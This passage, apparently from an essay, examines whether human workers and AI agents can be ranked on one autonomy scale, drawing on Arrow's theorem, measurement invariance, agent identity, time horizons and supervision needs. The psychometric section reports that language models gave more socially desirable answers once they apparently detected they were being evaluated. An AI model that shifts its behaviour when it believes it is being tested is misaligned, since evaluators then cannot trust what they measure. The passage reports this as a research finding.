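The safest way to avoid this problem is to rank one worker above another only when the first rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The first then *dominates* the second, whatever the labels. If the agent's goal choice rose to 2, its ratings would be 2, 3 and 5, and it would dominate the engineer. With their current ratings, neither dominates the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. The result is a partial order, meaning that some pairs are left unranked.

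D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, study how people apply words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "democratic", which also have several dimensions. They think dominance leaves too many pairs unranked to explain ordinary usage. We call one friend healthier than another without first checking that she has a better heart, better joints and better cholesterol.

Ranking workers by who is ahead on more dimensions settles more pairs, but it can produce a circle. Suppose that on goal choice, method and unreviewed time, an engineer has levels 3, 1 and 2, a student 2, 3 and 1, and an agent 1, 2 and 3. The engineer beats the student on goal choice and unreviewed time, the student beats the agent on goal choice and method, and the agent beats the engineer on method and unreviewed time. Each ranks above one of the others and below the third, so the rule doesn't put them in order.

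These difficulties are examples of a general result that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents it as a startling answer to the question of how to turn several people's preferences into one ranking. D'Ambrosio and Hedden put dimensions in the place of voters. Suppose each dimension gives only an order, and there are at least three workers to rank. A grader might reasonably want a rule with the following features:

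- It works for every possible combination of levels.
- It ranks every pair of workers, without circles.
- A worker who is higher on every dimension ranks higher overall.
- The ranking of two workers depends only on their own levels.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem proves that no rule has all of these properties. A panel of graders would face the further difficulty that one dimension, like one person, may dominate the result. List (2002) found this in *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, which extended the theorem to groups whose members judge the alternatives on several dimensions.

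Hours of unreviewed time carry more information than levels, but measuring only some dimensions this finely may not help combine them all into one ranking. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) examines a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about combining dimensions measured on different types of scale. She assumed that the overall ranking should not depend on the units or labels a grader uses, and that tiny changes in the ratings should not overturn a clear ranking. Combined with conditions much like Arrow's, these assumptions imply that the ranking must ignore every dimension except those of one scale type.

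Suppose, for example, that the engineer works three hours without review and the agent five, with goal choice still at level 2 for the engineer and level 1 for the agent, and the grader ranks the agent higher. The numbers 3 and 5 could stand for hours or seconds, and the levels 2 and 1 could just as well be labelled 5 and 1. If the ranking can't depend on the unit or the labels, the grader must also rank a worker who chooses no goals and goes five seconds without review above one who chooses all her goals and goes three seconds. No sensible way of trading goal choice against time could meet that requirement.

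Hedden and Nebel answer that the requirement treats two kinds of change as one. Writing five hours as 18,000 seconds changes only the description, while replacing five hours with five seconds changes the facts, and a ranking may respond to facts. A grader who keeps track of units can therefore rank the agent higher when the times are in hours and lower when they are in seconds. This seems right, and it means an overall ranking of autonomy is at least possible.

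But it does not provide the ranking. Hedden and Nebel leave many ways of combining dimensions open, and expect the reasons for choosing one to differ from concept to concept. A grader could rank by goal choice first and use unreviewed time only to break ties. The agent could never overtake the engineer under that rule, even if it worked for a year without review, unless it gained some say over its goals. A grader who prefers weights would rank the engineer higher only if one step of goal choice counts for more than two steps of unreviewed time. People with different priorities may choose different weights, as with Bailyn's two kinds of autonomy.

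D'Ambrosio and Hedden would call the comparison vague. On their view, one worker is definitely more autonomous than another if every acceptable way of combining the dimensions ranks the first higher. If the rankings differ, there is no definite answer. A principal investigator who sets her own agenda and answers to a funder every four years is definitely more autonomous than a technician with a checklist. The comparison between the engineer and the agent is vague, as most interesting comparisons between people and machines probably will be.

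Weights might also depend on the kind of worker. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that agility could matter less to a horse's athleticism than to a basketball player's. An hour without review might likewise matter more for an agent than for a person, because an agent can make thousands of changes in that time. Two workers with identical ratings could then differ in autonomy. Hedden and Nebel would take this as a sign that the grader had not yet found the basic dimensions. The number of consequential decisions before a review might be more basic than the number of hours, and might deserve the same weight for everyone.

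An agency can also set the weights itself, as the American guide for grading researchers does with its points. The resulting ranking is complete and has no cycles, but it reflects the agency's priorities as well as the workers' autonomy. As a claim about autonomy itself, the premise holds only for pairs in which the difference is large or favors the same member on nearly every dimension.

### Whether the indicators mean the same

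A common scale also needs indicators that work in the same way for both groups. Statisticians describe an indicator with a simple equation:

score = starting point + loading × true level + noise

The loading is how much the score rises when the true level rises by one. Suppose a questionnaire has a loading of 1 for everyone, but a starting point of 1 for people and 2 for language models. A score of 4 then means a true level of 3 in a person and 2 in a model, so scores can be compared within each group but not between them. If the models' loading were 0.5, even differences between scores couldn't be compared across the groups, because a gap of two points would mean two levels among people and four among models.

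*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls measurement invariance a necessary condition for comparing populations. Strong invariance requires both groups to have the same intercepts and loadings, while a weaker form, metric invariance, requires only the same loadings. When a personality test fails this condition between people and language models, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in the models, if they have a personality at all.

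Most of the direct evidence comes from giving human questionnaires to language models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on personality and risk-taking and compared them with large samples of people. Between 81 and 90 per cent of the variation among models, but between 9 and 16 per cent of the variation among people, came from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to choose one labelled option, whatever the item was about.

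Good questionnaires guard against this tendency by asking about the same thing in opposite ways. A person who agrees that she decides how to do her work should disagree that her manager decides it. *GYROval* (2026), which describes the same tests, reports the expected negative correlations between people's averages on the two kinds of item (−0.69 to −0.82). The models' correlations were positive (+0.61 to +0.81), so models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite.

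*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews further failures. On a standard personality questionnaire, three models were biased towards agreement by up to 1.5 scale points. Their answers did not group into the traits that appear in human data, even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable. Models refused to answer human scales about 30 per cent of the time. Their answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they worked through more items, apparently because they detected that they were being evaluated. The shift was larger in more capable models.

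Models' scores also vary with the language of the test. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) gave models psychological tests in eight languages and found that scores in 43 of 112 subcategories differed from the English ones by 5 to 20.2 per cent. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the differences between them. Questionnaires that separate many traits in people may therefore measure largely one thing in models.

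These studies help predict how some measures of autonomy would behave, though they did not set out to compare autonomy. A model that agreed equally with everything would gain nothing on the Relative Autonomy Index, because the index's weights sum to zero. Socially desirable answers would distort the score more. If a model raised its ratings for interest and conviction by one point each, and lowered those for shame and reward by one point each, its index would rise by 6 points, a sixth of the whole range. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which gave seven instruments to nine models in Chinese and English, adds that a score may reflect doubt about whether a human question applies to an AI. A question about feeling ashamed of careless work could easily raise that doubt.

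Defenders of comparison can reply that strict invariance asks too much, because comparisons between groups of people often fail it too. *GYROval* reports that a well-known index of attitudes to personal freedom lacks invariance across countries. Only its questions about reproductive and sexual choices worked the same way everywhere, and Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects the strict requirement. The reply is fair when departures from invariance are small. If an index is slightly easier to score highly on in Sweden than in Japan, a large gap between the two countries may still be real. The reply is less convincing for a test on which one group gives contradictory answers and the other doesn't.

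A better reply is to observe what workers do instead of asking them. Behavioural measures can still be biased. Meyer and colleagues included behavioural tasks in their tests, and the models' bias towards one labelled option affected those too. Records of real work avoid that problem but can have others. A new engineer who asks fewer questions each month is probably becoming more independent, but an agent that asks fewer questions may either be better at its job or no longer detect when something has gone wrong. The number of questions would then have the opposite loading on autonomy in some agents.

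Researchers could test this before relying on such counts by giving engineers and agents the same tasks under three known sets of permissions and checking whether requests for approval fall by a similar amount in both groups. Until someone does, the premise is best supported when the indicator is a property of the finished work, such as whether a program runs, because the result means the same thing whoever produced it.

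### Who or what receives the grade

An engineer is one person, with one memory and one employment contract. What counts as one AI agent is less obvious. It might be the trained model, the model with its tools and instructions, a single run of that system, or all the copies running at the same time.

Grading a group of agents instead of a single agent can change the grade a great deal. Suppose an agent completes a certain kind of task half the time. If a laboratory runs five copies, their failures are unrelated, and a reliable test picks out any correct answer, the group will succeed about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If each copy works for three hours before anyone looks, the laboratory could report three hours of unreviewed work, or fifteen if it adds the copies' hours together.

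Human workers aren't completely separate from their colleagues and tools either. A principal investigator gets much of her work done through her staff, and an engineer would be far less capable without her notes and software. But an employer can usually distinguish the engineer from her team, and she remains the same person when the company buys new software. Replacing an agent's model may change nearly everything about how the agent behaves, even if its name, files and permissions stay the same.

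The simplest solution is to define the agent by its specification. The grader records the model and its version, the tools, the instructions, the permissions, the number of copies and the kind of work, and the grade applies only to that combination. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would work similarly, and car makers already publish fuel consumption for a particular engine and set of tyres. This makes the premise true for capability, authorisation and exercised independence, but the grade expires whenever someone changes the system.

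Specification works less well for personal autonomy, which concerns aims that someone keeps, revises and lives by. If a thousand copies of an agent receive different instructions in the morning and stop running by evening, it is unclear what would hold the agent's own aims. The trained model lasts longest, but it does nothing until someone runs it. A single run acts on aims but may exist for only a few minutes. Comparing an agent's self-government with a person's would require choosing between these answers first, although deciding which agent may edit a website does not.

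### Time as the common measure

Jaques's time span of discretion and METR's time horizon measure different things, although both can be expressed in hours, which makes time seem an attractive common scale.

| | Time span of discretion | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A job, as a manager has defined it | An AI system's ability |
| Whose time it counts | The job holder's own, in calendar time, including waiting | A skilled person's working time on the same task |
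| What ends the period | The target date, or a review of the holder's judgement | The completion of the task |
| Required success | None | A stated rate, usually 50 per cent |

Jaques's method would count nine months for the buyer who has to find a new steel supplier, but most of that time is spent waiting for samples and results. A skilled buyer might work on the task for only 60 hours, and an agent might need two hours of computing spread over the same nine months. All three figures are correct durations for the same task, but they are not interchangeable.

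A manager could give an agent a nine-month time span tomorrow by assigning it the task. If the agent had a 12-hour horizon, and its chance of success fell with task length as in the earlier example of METR's curve, it would have about a 17 per cent chance of doing the task properly (1 / (1 + 60/12)). We therefore couldn't tell whether the buyer or the agent was more autonomous by comparing a nine-month span with a 12-hour horizon.

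With some work, either measure could still be used on its own for both groups. A doctoral student could attempt METR's tasks, with the same instructions and a time limit, to get a horizon. This would reasonably compare capability on software tasks, where someone else has set the goal and a computer can often mark the answer.

Extending Jaques's measure to agents would require deciding what counts as a review. If the automated monitor on Anthropic's internal platform counts as a reviewer, the agents there have a time span of less than a second. If only people count, their time span may be hours or days. Even then, an agent can do so much in an hour that equal time spans for a person and an agent would represent very different amounts of trust. The horizon is closer than the time span to being a usable common scale, but it measures only capability.

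### Supervision as the common measure

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that, over the past two decades, researchers who defined robot autonomy precisely have mostly used a single scale of human involvement. It calls this scale narrow compared with accounts of human autonomy in philosophy, law and medicine. But the narrowness is partly an advantage for a common scale, because employees also have supervisors and their autonomy could be measured in the same way.

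Formosa describes three arrangements for robots that apply equally well to employees. In the first, someone else must choose what the worker does. In the second, someone else may step in and choose, and in the third, no one else has the chance to. These arrangements form a clear order from least to most authorisation, and an engineer and an AI agent can be at the same level for the same task.

The order shows how much supervision a worker gets, which may be more than their ability calls for, as it often is for trainee surgeons. A grader who wants to know how much supervision a worker *needs* could set a limit on serious errors and look for the lightest supervision that keeps to it. Suppose a laboratory finds these error rates for a student and an agent doing the same analyses:

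| | Nobody checks | Someone checks the finished work | Someone approves each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Agent | 4% | 3% | 1% |

If the laboratory accepts at most 2 per cent, the student needs a check at the end and the agent needs approval at each step. The agent needs more supervision even though it makes fewer mistakes alone, because its mistakes are harder to see in the finished work. If the laboratory accepts 5 per cent, the order reverses, because the agent needs no supervision and the student still needs a check at the end.

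The amount of supervision needed therefore depends on the task, the reviewer and the acceptable risk, and it cannot provide a general ranking of students and agents. Within those limits, it is the best single measure of the three candidates. Managers must decide every day how much supervision work needs, the measure applies to both groups, and errors in finished work mean the same whoever made them. However, it does not account for who chose the goal, so a perfectly reliable agent that did only what it was told would get the top grade.

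### A profile without a total

The remaining option is to report the dimensions separately, which avoids the need for one overall order. The engineer would score 2 on goal choice, 3 on method and 3 on unreviewed time. The agent would score 1, 3 and 5, with personal autonomy left blank. Each entry must still mean the same thing for people and machines, and the agent must be well defined, but an entry that fails either condition can be dropped without affecting the others.

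A profile is enough for most practical rules. A laboratory could require a second reader for any person or machine whose unreviewed time is at level 4 or above and whose goal choice is at level 2 or below, on the grounds that nobody who understands the purpose of the work is watching it. The rule would cover the agent and exempt the engineer. If the laboratory renumbered the levels and changed its limits to match, the rule would still cover the same cases.

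Hedden and Nebel would object that people often need an overall judgement as well as separate ones. An investor may want to know whether agents are becoming more autonomous, and a list of six trends is an unsatisfying answer if three go up and three go down. The investor can still get a definite answer where one profile dominates another. There is also a risk that readers will add up the columns themselves, though publishing the entries as words instead of numbers would make that harder.

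The number of entries should be limited. If the dimensions varied independently and never tied, dominance would rank one pair in four with three dimensions, but only one in 32 with six. A grader who kept splitting goal choice and method into finer parts would describe every worker in great detail but be able to compare almost none of them.
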